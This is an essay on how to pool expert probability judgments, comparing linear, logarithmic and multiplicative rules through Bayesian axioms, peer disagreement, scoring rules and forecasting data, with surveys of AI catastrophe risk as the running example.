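Dietrich and List would give up independence preservation without much regret, while Elkin and Pettigrew think it matters in practice. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of Bill and Sue, who bet together using the averages of their credences. Bill gives a biased coin a 25% chance of landing heads and gives rain a 70% chance. Sue gives 60% and 40%. Both consider the coin and the weather independent. Their linear pool assigns 20.75% to heads and rain together, but multiplying the pooled probabilities of heads and rain gives 23.4%. If Bill and Sue accept both calculations for every combination of coin and weather, a bookmaker can buy four bets from them, one on each combination, for a total of $947.50. One bet must pay $1,000, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens.

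This argument is weaker than it looks. Bill and Sue lose because they set two of the prices from the linear pool and the other two by multiplication. The linear pool's probabilities for the four combinations sum to 100%, so if Bill and Sue had used it for all four prices, the bookmaker could not have guaranteed himself a profit. They would then have had to accept that, for the two of them as a group, the coin carries some information about the weather, which is strange but not incoherent.

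For AI risk, the correlation that linear pooling introduces may be reasonable. Suppose A is a serious loss of control over an AI system and B is the failure of governments to respond. An optimist gives each 20%, a pessimist gives each 80%, and both treat the two as independent. If A happens, an onlooker who didn't know which of them to trust has reason to take the pessimist more seriously about B. The correlation in the linear pool reflects this, whereas a rule that preserved independence would leave B at 50%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a coin and the weather, because being right about one is little evidence of good judgment about the other.

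Dietrich and List add that two events can be independent in everyone's credences by accident, without any insight into what causes what. They suggest preserving only the independence that comes from the problem's causal structure. If the group's members insist on preserving all the independence they share, they have to give up having a single probability for each event, because the only rule Elkin and Pettigrew find that preserves it all returns a set of probability functions.

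The choice between eventwise independence and external Bayesianity is harder. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that failing external Bayesianity is not a serious fault. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing, but Daniel thought a horse called Sugar had very likely won yesterday's race, while Fang thought this very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, it seems natural to give Daniel's view of today's race more weight than before, and Fang's less. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that consistent updating of a linear pool does this by multiplying each expert's weight by the probability she had given to the evidence.

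For the experts at 10% and 50%, the weights change from 50% each to 34% and 66%. Averaging the updated credences with these new weights gives 63.2%, the same as pooling first and then updating. In the five-expert panel, a single piece of evidence raises the weight on the expert at 90% from 20% to 59%. It makes sense to give more weight to experts who predict successfully, but this is a large increase for one prediction, especially if the evidence is only a warning sign and the catastrophe itself is still in dispute. An analyst who surveys the experts again and takes an ordinary mean keeps the weights equal, so her new figure won't match the one she would get by updating her old average.

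Eventwise independence is also awkward because it applies to every event that the experts' opinions cover, including artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". We have no obvious reason to pool opinions about that combination without looking at what the experts think about blizzards and interest rates separately. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, therefore propose applying the requirement only to basic events. For example, the analyst first pools the probabilities of rain and of heat, then calculates the probability of "rain and heat" from those results and an estimate of how rain and heat are correlated.

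This gives the analyst limited freedom. Dietrich and List prove that a rule that also preserves consensus on all events must still be linear for the basic events if there are at least three of them and they don't form a chain in which each event (or its negation) implies the next. With fewer basic events, or with a chain, other rules are possible, but the result can then depend on which events the analyst treats as basic.

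For the two experts who divide their 20% for catastrophe as 1% and 19%, the pooled probabilities depend on which events the analyst treats as basic. If she treats catastrophe and extinction as basic and takes the geometric mean of odds for each, catastrophe gets 20% and extinction 4.6%. That leaves 15.4% for disempowerment, even though extinction and disempowerment each got 1% from one expert and 19% from the other. If she treats extinction and disempowerment as basic, each gets 4.6%, and catastrophe gets only 9.3%. If she treats all three as basic, she can only use linear pooling, which with equal weights gives extinction and disempowerment 10% each and catastrophe 20%. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test determines which events are basic.

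For a published survey average, eventwise independence seems more important than external Bayesianity. Readers would have good reason to distrust a probability of catastrophe that halved because the questionnaire divided catastrophe into two kinds. External Bayesianity matters more for a group that must keep revising a shared probability as evidence comes in, and logarithmic pooling over a fixed list of outcomes is the natural choice there.

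External Bayesianity and unanimity preservation are most convincing when all the experts have the same information. If five experts each arrive at 20% from separate evidence, a pooled probability of 20% may be wrong. For such cases, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with a requirement about evidence that only one expert has.

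## What does the average say about the evidence the experts hold?

Suppose a reader with no expertise of her own asks two experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and both say 10%. Every kind of average gives 10%, but that may not be what she should believe. She could instead treat the two answers as data and update on them by Bayes' rule, as she would with two thermometer readings. Statisticians call this the supra-Bayesian approach, and Dietrich and List trace it to a 1974 paper by Peter Morris. The reader takes the odds she would have given before hearing from the experts and multiplies them by

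P(both say 10%, given catastrophe) / P(both say 10%, given no catastrophe)

She can't work out this ratio from the two answers alone, because it depends on what evidence the experts have, how much of it they share, and what they believed before they saw it.

### Two experts who both say 10%

If the experts have exactly the same evidence and the reader trusts their interpretation of it, she should believe 10%, because the second expert's answer gives her no information beyond the first.

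Now suppose both experts started at 1% and reached 10% after seeing different evidence. Their odds went from 1/99 to 1/9, so each expert's evidence must be 11 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply 1/99 by 11 twice, which gives odds of 121 to 99, or 55%. If both experts had started at 50%, each would have seen evidence against catastrophe, and the two pieces together would give odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%.

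The 55% and the 1.2% both assume that the evidence is conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether catastrophe was coming, one expert's evidence would be no help in predicting the other's. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the general formula for n experts who share a starting point. For a yes-or-no event it is

pooled odds = (product of the experts' odds) / (starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹

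Each expert's odds already include the starting odds, so multiplying the experts' odds together counts the starting odds n times, and the division removes the extra copies. The formula doesn't include the content of the evidence, which is useful when the evidence is too complex or too personal to describe. But the experts have to report what they believed before as well as what they believe now, and AI Impacts asks only for their current belief in its extinction question.

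For the five-expert panel, the starting point makes an enormous difference, even though the experts' current credences are the same in every row.

| Shared starting point | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1 in 835,000 |

If the experts started at 1%, the one now at 90% must have seen evidence 891 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. That easily outweighs the evidence of the one expert who moved down.

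Conditional independence can matter just as much. Suppose three players, A, B and C, each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each say privately how likely C is to win. If A says 50%, she can't have the king, because she would then have said 0%. If B also says 50%, he doesn't have it either, so C must have it and is certain to win. The two 50% estimates should therefore combine to 100%, which no average could give. Dietrich's formula gives only 67%, since both players started at one in three. It fails because the evidence isn't conditionally independent. If neither C nor A has the king, B must have it.

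In principle the supra-Bayesian approach handles all these cases, but the reader needs a probability for every combination of answers the experts might give, both if a catastrophe will happen and if it won't. Dietrich points out that a group trying to agree on those probabilities might face a harder pooling problem than the original. Bradley, in *Learning from Others*, adds that opinions about opinions may also be evidence, as may opinions about those, and so on. Theorists have therefore looked for simple rules that give the same result as full updating in particular situations.

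### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List consider two extremes. They argue that logarithmic pooling suits experts who have all the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, and that multiplicative pooling suits experts whose information is private apart from some common background. They defend linear pooling only as a fair procedure, not as a way to combine evidence.

External Bayesianity gives the wrong result when experts hold private information. Suppose each of five experts receives a separate item of evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe will occur as if it won't. Each expert's odds of catastrophe rise tenfold. External Bayesianity then requires the group's odds to rise tenfold too, as if there were only one item, but the five items together should raise the odds by a factor of 100,000.

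For private information, Dietrich and List propose individualwise Bayesianity instead, which requires the pooled probability to be the same whether one expert learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. If two experts start at 10% and one learns something ten times likelier given catastrophe than given no catastrophe, she moves to 52.6%. A group that pooled first and then learned her evidence would also move to 52.6%, but pooling after she updates gives only 31.3% with the arithmetic mean and 26% with the geometric mean of odds.

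Only multiplicative rules satisfy this requirement. If every expert starts by giving all outcomes the same probability, the rule returns some pooled opinion P₀. When the first expert learns evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to some set of probabilities P₁, her opinion becomes P₁. The axiom requires the pooled opinion to change in the same way, so it becomes P₀ × P₁, rescaled. Repeating this for every expert gives P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, which is the multiplicative rule. If all the experts instead started with the same opinion p and have learned nothing since, the pooled opinion should still be p, so P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, as in Dietrich's formula.

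Experts with different starting points need both rules. Dietrich and List suggest pooling the starting points geometrically, because those rest on the same background information, and then adding each expert's private evidence. If two experts both say 10%, but one started at 1% and the other at 50%, their pooled starting point is 9.1%. Their evidence points in opposite directions and nearly cancels out, so adding it raises the result only to 10.9%.

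Most real cases fall between the two extremes. Suppose again that two experts' probabilities rose from 1% to 10%, but that half of each rise, on the log-odds scale, came from a report they had both read. The analyst should count the report once and each expert's private evidence once. The combined log-odds then rise one and a half times as much as each expert's did, which gives a probability of 27%.

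Partly separate evidence is therefore a reason to extremize the average, which means moving its log-odds further from the starting point. For n experts who share a starting point, the right factor by which to multiply the average's distance from it in log-odds ranges from 1, when they share all their evidence, to n, when their evidence is conditionally independent.

But ordinary extremizing moves the estimate away from 50%, which is correct only if the experts started at 50%. With a factor of 1.5, it lowers an estimate of 10% to 3.6%, whereas the same factor applied from a starting point of 1% raises the estimate to 27%. The usual method can therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction for an event that most people would have thought very unlikely before they looked into it.

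### The case for multiplying

In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg defend multiplicative pooling, or upco, with an example about a coin of unknown bias. Two friends start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each then tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their opinions about the bias produces a curve with two humps. Upco produces a curve with a single hump centred on 50%, which is exactly the curve that someone who had seen all 40 tosses, half of them heads, would have.

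The result holds for any hypotheses that make the two people's evidence conditionally independent, provided the other person started with equal probabilities for all of them. If she started with unequal probabilities and the reader knows them, the reader can divide them out. If the reader doesn't know them, upco still takes in all the evidence, but it also mixes her starting opinion into the reader's own. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that this can be an advantage. Following the philosopher Ned Hall, they distinguish a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at interpreting it. An analyst's starting opinion may reflect insight that the reader lacks.

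Upco is less reliable when people pool more than once. If the friends pool their opinions, toss the coin again separately and then pool a second time, both opinions already reflect the first 40 tosses, so upco counts those tosses twice. They can correct for this only by keeping track of what they have already learned from each other.

Their later paper, *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), argues for upco on the different ground that the order in which someone reads two opinions shouldn't affect where she ends up. Suppose a voter who is 40% sure that a candidate will win reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging moves her to 60%, while upco moves her to 73%. She adjusts her related opinions to match, then reads a second columnist, who puts another candidate's chances at 60%. With the probabilities in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, averaging leaves her 63% sure of the second candidate if she reads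 about him first and 59% sure if she reads about him last. With upco she ends at 72% in either order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only upco always makes the order irrelevant. The pooled probability must rise with the voter's when the columnist says 50%, and it must have no sudden jumps. The rule must also treat the two people alike and return 50% when both say 50%. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that these conditions suit every case, and the last one is questionable for AI risk. If two experts had each moved from 1% to 50% on separate evidence, their combined evidence would justify 99%.

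### Deferring to two experts at once

Suppose a reader uses averaging as a policy for learning from experts. She will adopt the forecaster Al's probability of rain if she hears only his, Bert's if she hears only Bert's, and an average with fixed weights if she hears both. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that a coherent reader can follow all three rules only if she is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

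In Bradley's example, if Al forecasts a 0% chance of rain, the reader rules out rain, and no forecast from Bert should change that. She must therefore give Bert no weight. By the same reasoning, she must give Al no weight if Bert says 0%. The weights would have to depend on the forecasts, but the policy fixed them in advance.

The general proof, which both Bradley and Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, set out, doesn't need forecasts of zero. Let a be Al's forecast, b Bert's and w the weight on Al. When the reader has heard only Al, her credence is a. She can't expect Bert's forecast to move her in a particular direction, because she would then have moved already. Her expected final credence is therefore also a. But her final credence will be wa + (1 − w)b, so she must expect b to equal a on average. By the same reasoning, when she has heard only Bert, she must expect a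 to equal b on average. These two conditions imply that the expected values of ab, a² and b² are all the same, so that

E[(a − b)²] = E(a²) − 2E(ab) + E(b²) = 0

A squared difference can average zero only if the difference is zero with probability 1. In practice, a reader who hears an unusually high forecast from Al would normally expect Bert's to be high too, but less so.

Pettigrew and Weisberg report a proof by Snow Zhang that, with finitely many possibilities, the same conflict arises for any rule that always gives a result strictly between two different forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the geometric mean of odds is one such rule. Upco avoids the conflict because its result can lie outside the range of the forecasts.

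There are several ways to defend averaging, but all of them give something up. Gallow suggests that the reader might not defer fully to either forecaster alone. In one example, where each forecast can only be 33% or 67%, the reader moves to 42% after hearing 33% from Al alone, and to 33% only if Bert also says 33%. If they disagree, she stays at 50%. These credences are coherent, and equal-weight averaging is then correct. Alternatively, she could rank the experts and ignore Bert whenever she has heard from Al. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result to more rules and also consider trusting the experts imperfectly. They find it odd that, under the original conditions, whether the reader can trust one expert depends on what the other is like.

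Steele (2012), in *Testimony as evidence*, first defends averaging against an earlier argument of Bradley's, but finds that the defence requires an extremely nuanced interpretation of the weights, and ultimately rules out the standard version of averaging. According to Bradley, Steele proposed choosing the weights separately for each set of exclusive outcomes. Bradley replies with a case where Anne has seen that A is true and Bob has seen that B is true. Each gives "A and B" a probability of only 10%, so any average is also 10%, even though their combined evidence establishes that A and B are both true.

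Averaging does much better when the experts are estimating a chance. Suppose the two friends with the coin had each got 5 heads in 20 tosses. Each would give the next toss a 27.3% probability of heads. Someone who had seen all 40 tosses would say 26.2%, so the average is almost right, while multiplying the friends' odds gives 12.3%. Multiplying fails because the friends' evidence isn't conditionally independent given the result of the next toss. Both samples depend on the coin's bias, and one toss reveals little about it. The same could be true of AI risk. If two experts have separate evidence about how hard it is to control advanced AI, that evidence would be correlated even for someone who knew the outcome. Their agreement on 10% would be much weaker grounds for moving away from 10% than Dietrich's formula implies.

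### Disagreement about the same evidence

The proofs against averaging concern experts with different information. Bradley leaves open how to respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same information and is equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, which Elkin and Pettigrew recount, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen argues that both should become less confident and take the two answers equally seriously. Neither can dismiss the other's answer simply because it differs from her own.

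Under Adam Elga's equal weight view, if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to be right, a disagreement shouldn't make you think that you are more likely to be right. Averaging your credences is an extra step, though many philosophers take the view to mean that peers should do so. The view is about how likely each person is to have judged correctly, and averaging is one way to turn that into a probability of catastrophe.

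On steadfast views, a person may sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly originally argued that the two opinions cancel out as evidence, leaving only the evidence both people had before, so whoever had judged it correctly could keep her opinion. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), Kelly moved to a total evidence view, on which the right response depends on both the original evidence and the facts about who believes what. Kelly objects that, on the equal weight view, peers can turn unreasonable opinions into a reasonable one by averaging them. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, but two peers misread it, and one says 60% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference, their 70% would count as reasonable on the equal weight view, although neither had any good reason for a figure near it.

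Another problem is that an expert's final estimate can depend on the order in which she talks to her peers. Gardiner argues in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that conciliation, as philosophers usually understand it, has this effect when there are several peers. Someone at 10% who averages with a peer at 50% and then with one at 90% ends at 60%, but in the reverse order she ends at 50%. A survey mean avoids this problem because the analyst combines all the answers at once. The debate over conciliation is still open. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, defends it against recent critics by arguing that some of the objections apply to evidence about one's own reasoning in general, not specifically to peers.

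Part of the disagreement is about the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports at most one opinion. If that is true, at least one of two peers with different credences has made a mistake, and averaging might reduce the error. If evidence permits several opinions, experts at 5% and 20% might both be reasonable, and averaging their estimates needn't reduce any error.

### Which kind of evidence do AI risk experts have?

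Most arguments about AI catastrophe are in print. An expert at 0.1% can read nearly everything that persuaded an expert at 90%, and the two probably differ mainly in how much weight they give to the same arguments and analogies. Some evidence is private, since staff at AI companies see test results before publication and researchers have practical experience that they may struggle to put into words. But evidence strong enough to move someone from 0.1% to 90% would have to be about 9,000 times more likely if catastrophe will happen than if it won't. It is hard to believe that many experts have such strong evidence and have failed to convey it to their colleagues.

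Treating the answers to a large survey as independent evidence would also give absurd results, even with a correction for the starting point. If AI Impacts' 1,489 respondents had all moved from 9% to 10%, Dietrich's formula would make catastrophe practically certain, with odds of more than 10⁷⁴ to 1. If they had all come down to 10% from 11%, it would make safety practically certain instead. Nobody can say whether the starting point for AI risk was 9% or 11%, or even what a starting point would mean for a researcher who has thought about the subject for years.

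The shared-evidence case is therefore the better approximation, so there is little reason to extremize. Each expert's log-odds might be the log-odds the evidence supports plus a personal error. If these errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they tend to cancel out in the geometric mean of odds, and adding experts makes the result more reliable without moving it further from 50%. If the errors are instead symmetric in percentage points, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. We can't tell from the answers alone which assumption is right. Errors that the experts share, perhaps because they read the same books or trained in the same field, won't cancel out under either rule.

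How much a reader should learn from the average then depends on what she already knows. If she hasn't studied the arguments, the experts' answers are her best evidence of how strong those arguments are. If she has, the question is how much more likely researchers would be to give a median of 10% in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they would have formed their opinions from much the same books and papers in either world, they would be about equally likely to give that median in both. She could still discover from their answers that she had misjudged an argument, but she would learn few new facts about AI from them.

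## Is an average guaranteed to be more accurate than the people averaged?

Under the Brier score, the most common measure of accuracy, the arithmetic mean of several people's probabilities never does worse than those people do on average. This is true whatever evidence they have, however biased they are, and whether or not the event happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who gives catastrophe a 20% probability scores 0.04 if there is no catastrophe and 0.64 if there is one.

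To see why the mean has this advantage, let t be the truth, pᵢ an expert's probability and m the mean. The expert's error, t − pᵢ, is the sum of (t − m) and (m − pᵢ). Squaring that sum and averaging over the experts gives

average of (t − pᵢ)² = (t − m)² + average of (m − pᵢ)²

The squaring also produces a term 2(t − m)(m − pᵢ), but it averages to zero because the experts' differences from their own mean cancel out. On the left is the average expert's penalty. On the right are the mean's penalty and the variance of the answers, which measures how spread out they are. The variance doesn't depend on t, so the mean's lead over the average expert is the same whatever happens. For the five-expert panel the lead is 0.117 (the figures below are rounded):

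| Brier penalty | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five experts' penalties | 0.171 | 0.706 |
| Penalty of their mean, 23.2% | 0.054 | 0.590 |

### Better than the average expert, but not than every expert

Elkin and Pettigrew call this result the Diversity Prediction Theorem and credit it to Francis Galton (1907) and Scott Page (2007). It applies to any numerical estimate, and they illustrate it with a contest to guess the weight of a marrow. Lila says 100 kg, Mona 94 and Nomy 93, and the marrow weighs 91. The squared error of their mean is 21.8, below their average squared error of 31.3. But Mona's squared error is 9 and Nomy's is 4, so two of the three contestants were more accurate than the mean.

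Individual experts on the panel can also be more accurate than its mean. If there is no catastrophe, four of the five experts beat the mean, and the expert at 5% gets a penalty of 0.0025, less than a twentieth of the mean's. If there is a catastrophe, only the expert at 90% beats the mean. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the mean was about 18% and the median 10%, so if no catastrophe happens, at least half of the respondents will have been more accurate than their mean.

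The theorem's name also wrongly suggests that disagreement improves the mean. The panel's mean of 23.2% would get the same penalty if all five experts had said 23.2%. Disagreement increases the mean's advantage over the experts only by raising their average penalty.

The lead also depends on squaring the errors. If we measured error as the plain distance between the probability and the truth, the panel's mean and its average expert would have the same error, 0.232 if no catastrophe occurs and 0.768 if one does. But plain distance is a poor way to score probabilities, because anyone with a credence below 50% would expect to do best by answering 0%, as Pettigrew (2016) points out in *On the accuracy of group credences*.

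Elkin and Pettigrew prove that only the equal-weight mean is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the experts are on average when the true value could be any number. For the probability of a single event, the truth can only be 0 or 1, so other figures can also meet this standard. Any figure between 16.0% and 41.3% would beat the panel's average expert whether or not a catastrophe occurs. The median (5%) and the logarithmic pool (6.1%) are too low. If a catastrophe occurs, their penalties are 0.90 and 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the average expert.

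### What the experts themselves would expect

A more ambitious argument for linear pooling relies on what the experts expect before anyone knows the outcome. It uses proper scoring rules, on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her actual credence. The Brier score is one. Someone with credence c who reports x expects a penalty of

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = c(1 − c) + (x − c)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, so she expects a number closer to her own credence to do better than one further away.

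Pettigrew imagines three climate scientists who assign probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50% to a particular rise in sea level. If someone proposed 10% as the group's credence, all three would expect 20% to be more accurate. If the proposal were 30%, they wouldn't all expect any one alternative to be more accurate, because moving closer to one scientist's credence would mean moving further from another's. Pettigrew proves that this holds when accuracy is measured by any continuous proper scoring rule, added up over any finite set of propositions. If the group's credences aren't a weighted average of the members' credences, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. If they are a weighted average, there is no alternative that every member expects to be more accurate.

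Pettigrew gets from the theorem to linear pooling by adding the premise that a group can't hold one set of credences if all its members expect another set to be more accurate. He doesn't think a group must accept everything its members agree on. The three scientists agree that the probability isn't 21%, for example, but 21% could still be a sensible figure for the group.

For a single yes-or-no question, the theorem rules out very little. Weighted averages of the panel's credences can take any value from 0.1% to 90%, and Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights open, so the median and the logarithmic pool both count as weighted averages. Only the multiplicative pool, at one in 835,000, is outside the range. The answers in AI Impacts' 2023 data ran from 0% to 100%, so the theorem would allow any figure there.

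When there are three outcomes, two experts who disagree can both prefer to be represented by the equal-weight mean rather than the logarithmic pool. The two experts from the earlier example agree on 20% for catastrophe but divide it between the two kinds in opposite ways (1% and 19%), so the logarithmic pool lowers it to 9.8%. If we add up the Brier penalties for the three outcomes, each expert expects a total penalty of 0.340 for the mean and 0.356 for the logarithmic pool.

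The argument also requires the members' weights to change with new evidence, by the rule Raiffa described. Julia Staffel objects that a single prediction can then change the weights too much. Pettigrew replies that the next event could reverse the change, and that credences about a coin behave the same way. If you know that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and 1,000 tosses have split evenly, one more head raises your credence in the higher bias from 50% to 80%. The comparison is imperfect, because you know one of the two biases is correct, whereas two experts could both be wrong.

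Sarah Moss had earlier taken a different approach in *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise* (2011). She defines a perfect compromise as one that maximizes the average of the accuracy each person expects, given her own credence. If everyone uses the same proper scoring rule, the perfect compromise is the arithmetic mean of their credences, m. This is because the average of their expected penalties equals the expected penalty calculated with m, which is lowest when the group reports m, since the rule is proper. If they measure accuracy in different ways, the compromise need not be the mean.

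Pettigrew objects that Moss begs the question because she takes an arithmetic mean of the members' expectations, when the dispute is over whether opinions should be combined that way. A different method can give a different result. For example, a group could minimize the largest extra Brier loss that any member expects from adopting the group's figure instead of her own. The panel would then choose the midpoint between its lowest and highest credences, which is 45%.

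### Measuring how far a group is from its members

One can also look for the probability closest to all of the members' probabilities, rather than asking what the members expect. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a lawsuit that depends on what a company believed. Its three executives disagreed, and each could object to any group credence further from their own than necessary. With squared distance, the closest credence is again the arithmetic mean.

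The usual alternative is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from the log score. The log score penalizes a forecaster by −ln q, where q is the probability she gave to what actually happened. It is a proper scoring rule, and it has no upper limit. The divergence of Q from P is the extra penalty that someone who believes P expects if she reports Q instead:

D(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P × ln(P/Q)

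The order matters. Someone who believes 50% expects to lose 1.61 by reporting 1%, but someone who believes 1% expects to lose only 0.64 by reporting 50%. An analyst who wants to minimize the total divergence between the pool and the experts therefore has two ways to do it, and they lead to different rules, as Abbas showed in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*:

- Minimizing the sum of D(expert‖pool) gives the linear pool.
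- Minimizing the sum of D(pool‖expert) gives the logarithmic pool.

With the expert first, the calculation is Moss's again. It adds up what each expert expects to lose if the group reports the pool instead of her own credence, and since the log score is proper, the mean minimizes the total. With the pool first, let L be the logarithmic pool and Z the sum of the weighted geometric means before rescaling. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) sets out the identity

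weighted average of D(Q‖expert) = D(Q‖L) − ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on Q, so the best choice is Q = L. (Researchers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but they don't agree on which is which. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) the forward direction yields the linear pool, and in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) it yields the logarithmic one.)

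The executives have more reason to use the expert-first version, since it measures how bad the group's figure looks to them. The pool-first version can still be a reasonable way to define a compromise, but it assumes that the pool is correct and measures how wrong the experts it came from would then be.

### A pooling rule for each scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that the link between scores and pools is general. In their example, a meteorologist must give a governor one probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, but three weather models she trusts equally give 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%. They argue that which one she should report depends on how she measures accuracy.

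For a yes-or-no event, Neyman and Roughgarden look at how much a forecaster's score changes depending on whether the event happens. Under the Brier score, someone who reports p does better by 2p − 1 if the event happens than if it doesn't (when p is below 50%, this is negative and she does worse). Under the log score, the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is her log-odds. They average this difference over the experts and pick the probability whose difference equals that average. With the Brier score, this means averaging the probabilities (the linear pool), and with the log score, it means averaging the log-odds (the logarithmic pool).

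By construction, a change in the outcome changes the pool's score and the average expert's score by the same amount, so the pool's lead is the same either way. The variance identity is the Brier version of this result. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no other probability has a larger guaranteed lead. Even to match that lead, another probability would have to score at least as well as the matched pool whether or not the event happened. Someone whose credence equalled the pool would then expect to do no worse by reporting that other probability, which a proper scoring rule doesn't allow.

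Under the log score, the panel's penalties are:

| Log penalty | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five experts' penalties | 0.518 | 3.245 |
| Logarithmic pool, 6.1% | 0.063 | 2.790 |
| Linear pool, 23.2% | 0.264 | 1.460 |

The logarithmic pool beats the average expert by about 0.45 whether or not there is a catastrophe. The linear pool beats the average expert by 0.25 if there is no catastrophe and by 1.78 if there is one. An analyst who prefers the log score can therefore beat the average expert with either pool. She needs the logarithmic pool only if she wants the largest guaranteed margin, and in this example that margin is much smaller than the linear pool's if there is a catastrophe.

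The linear pool is safer than the logarithmic pool when each is compared with the best expert instead of the average one. The mean of five probabilities is at least a fifth of any one of them, so under the log score the linear pool's penalty can't exceed the best expert's by more than ln 5, or 1.61. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, because one expert who was nearly certain of the wrong outcome can pull the pooled probability of the right one arbitrarily close to zero. With more than a thousand respondents, however, the linear pool's limit is above 6.9, so the guarantee is weak.

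Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% expects to lose exactly as much by misreporting as someone who believes 50% and reports 50.9%. Under the log score, the first person expects to lose about 87 times as much as the second. For AI risk, the log score seems closer to what matters, since a government might spend very different amounts on a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk. This gives some support for the logarithmic pool, if the aim is a guaranteed improvement over the average expert.

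### Accuracy for someone outside the group

Suppose a local official who knows nothing about housing must form an opinion about a housing project. Elkin and Pettigrew compare two policies for her, picking one expert at random and averaging all the experts' probabilities. The variance identity shows that averaging has the lower expected Brier penalty, whatever the truth turns out to be. If those are her only options, this is a good reason to average. But she may have better ones, such as following the expert with the best record or examining the arguments herself, and the identity doesn't show whether averaging beats those. Another problem with averaging is that she can't coherently defer both to each expert alone and to their average unless she is sure that the experts will agree.

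Pettigrew's argument gives an outsider less reason to rely on the average than it gives the group. He presents it as an account of how to summarize the members' opinions, and such a summary can differ from what they collectively know. In his example, two historians search separate archives for two documents that would together prove a controversial theory. Each finds one and thinks the other has probably failed, so both give the theory a low credence. Both would expect a low figure for the group to be more accurate than a high one, but an outsider who had heard what each found would know that the theory is true. Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. The two peers in Kelly's example misread their evidence, so both would expect 60% to be more accurate than the 5% it supports.

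Elkin and Pettigrew accept that the members' approval matters only when someone is speaking for the group or holding it responsible. It matters when a newspaper reports what AI researchers think, but a minister who is deciding what to believe about the likelihood of catastrophe doesn't need it.

Even the choice of score may not matter for the minister. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that once someone has the correct probability given the reports, stating it gives her the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. The choice between the Brier score and the log score affects which pool to use only for someone who can't work out that probability and relies on a guarantee instead.

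Some assumptions about the experts would help her choose. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* supports logarithmic pooling for calibrated experts, meaning that events they give a 0.1% chance happen one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, and the logarithmic pool gives that forecast more influence than the mean does. But nobody can check whether an AI expert's 0.1% is calibrated.

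Without an assumption of this kind, the minister needs her own probability of catastrophe to judge which pool is likely to be more accurate. Under the Brier score, she should expect the panel's mean to do better than its logarithmic pool if her probability is above 14.7%, the midpoint between the two, and worse if it is below. Under the log score, the threshold is about 13%. Under either score, she would expect her own probability to do better than both pools.

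## Which rule has predicted best where the outcomes are known?

In two large tests on real forecasts, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both the median and the arithmetic mean. The first, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), pooled the forecasts of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the other two, and extremizing improved it further. The best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. For the five-expert panel, whose geometric mean of odds is 6.1%, extremizing by the lower factor gives 4.0% and by the higher one gives about one in 44,000.

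*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites this result and a 2021 comparison as evidence that logarithmic pooling performs very well on real data. The 2021 work used Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and its larger sample has 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers. It scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower penalties are better:

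| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.410 | 0.370 |

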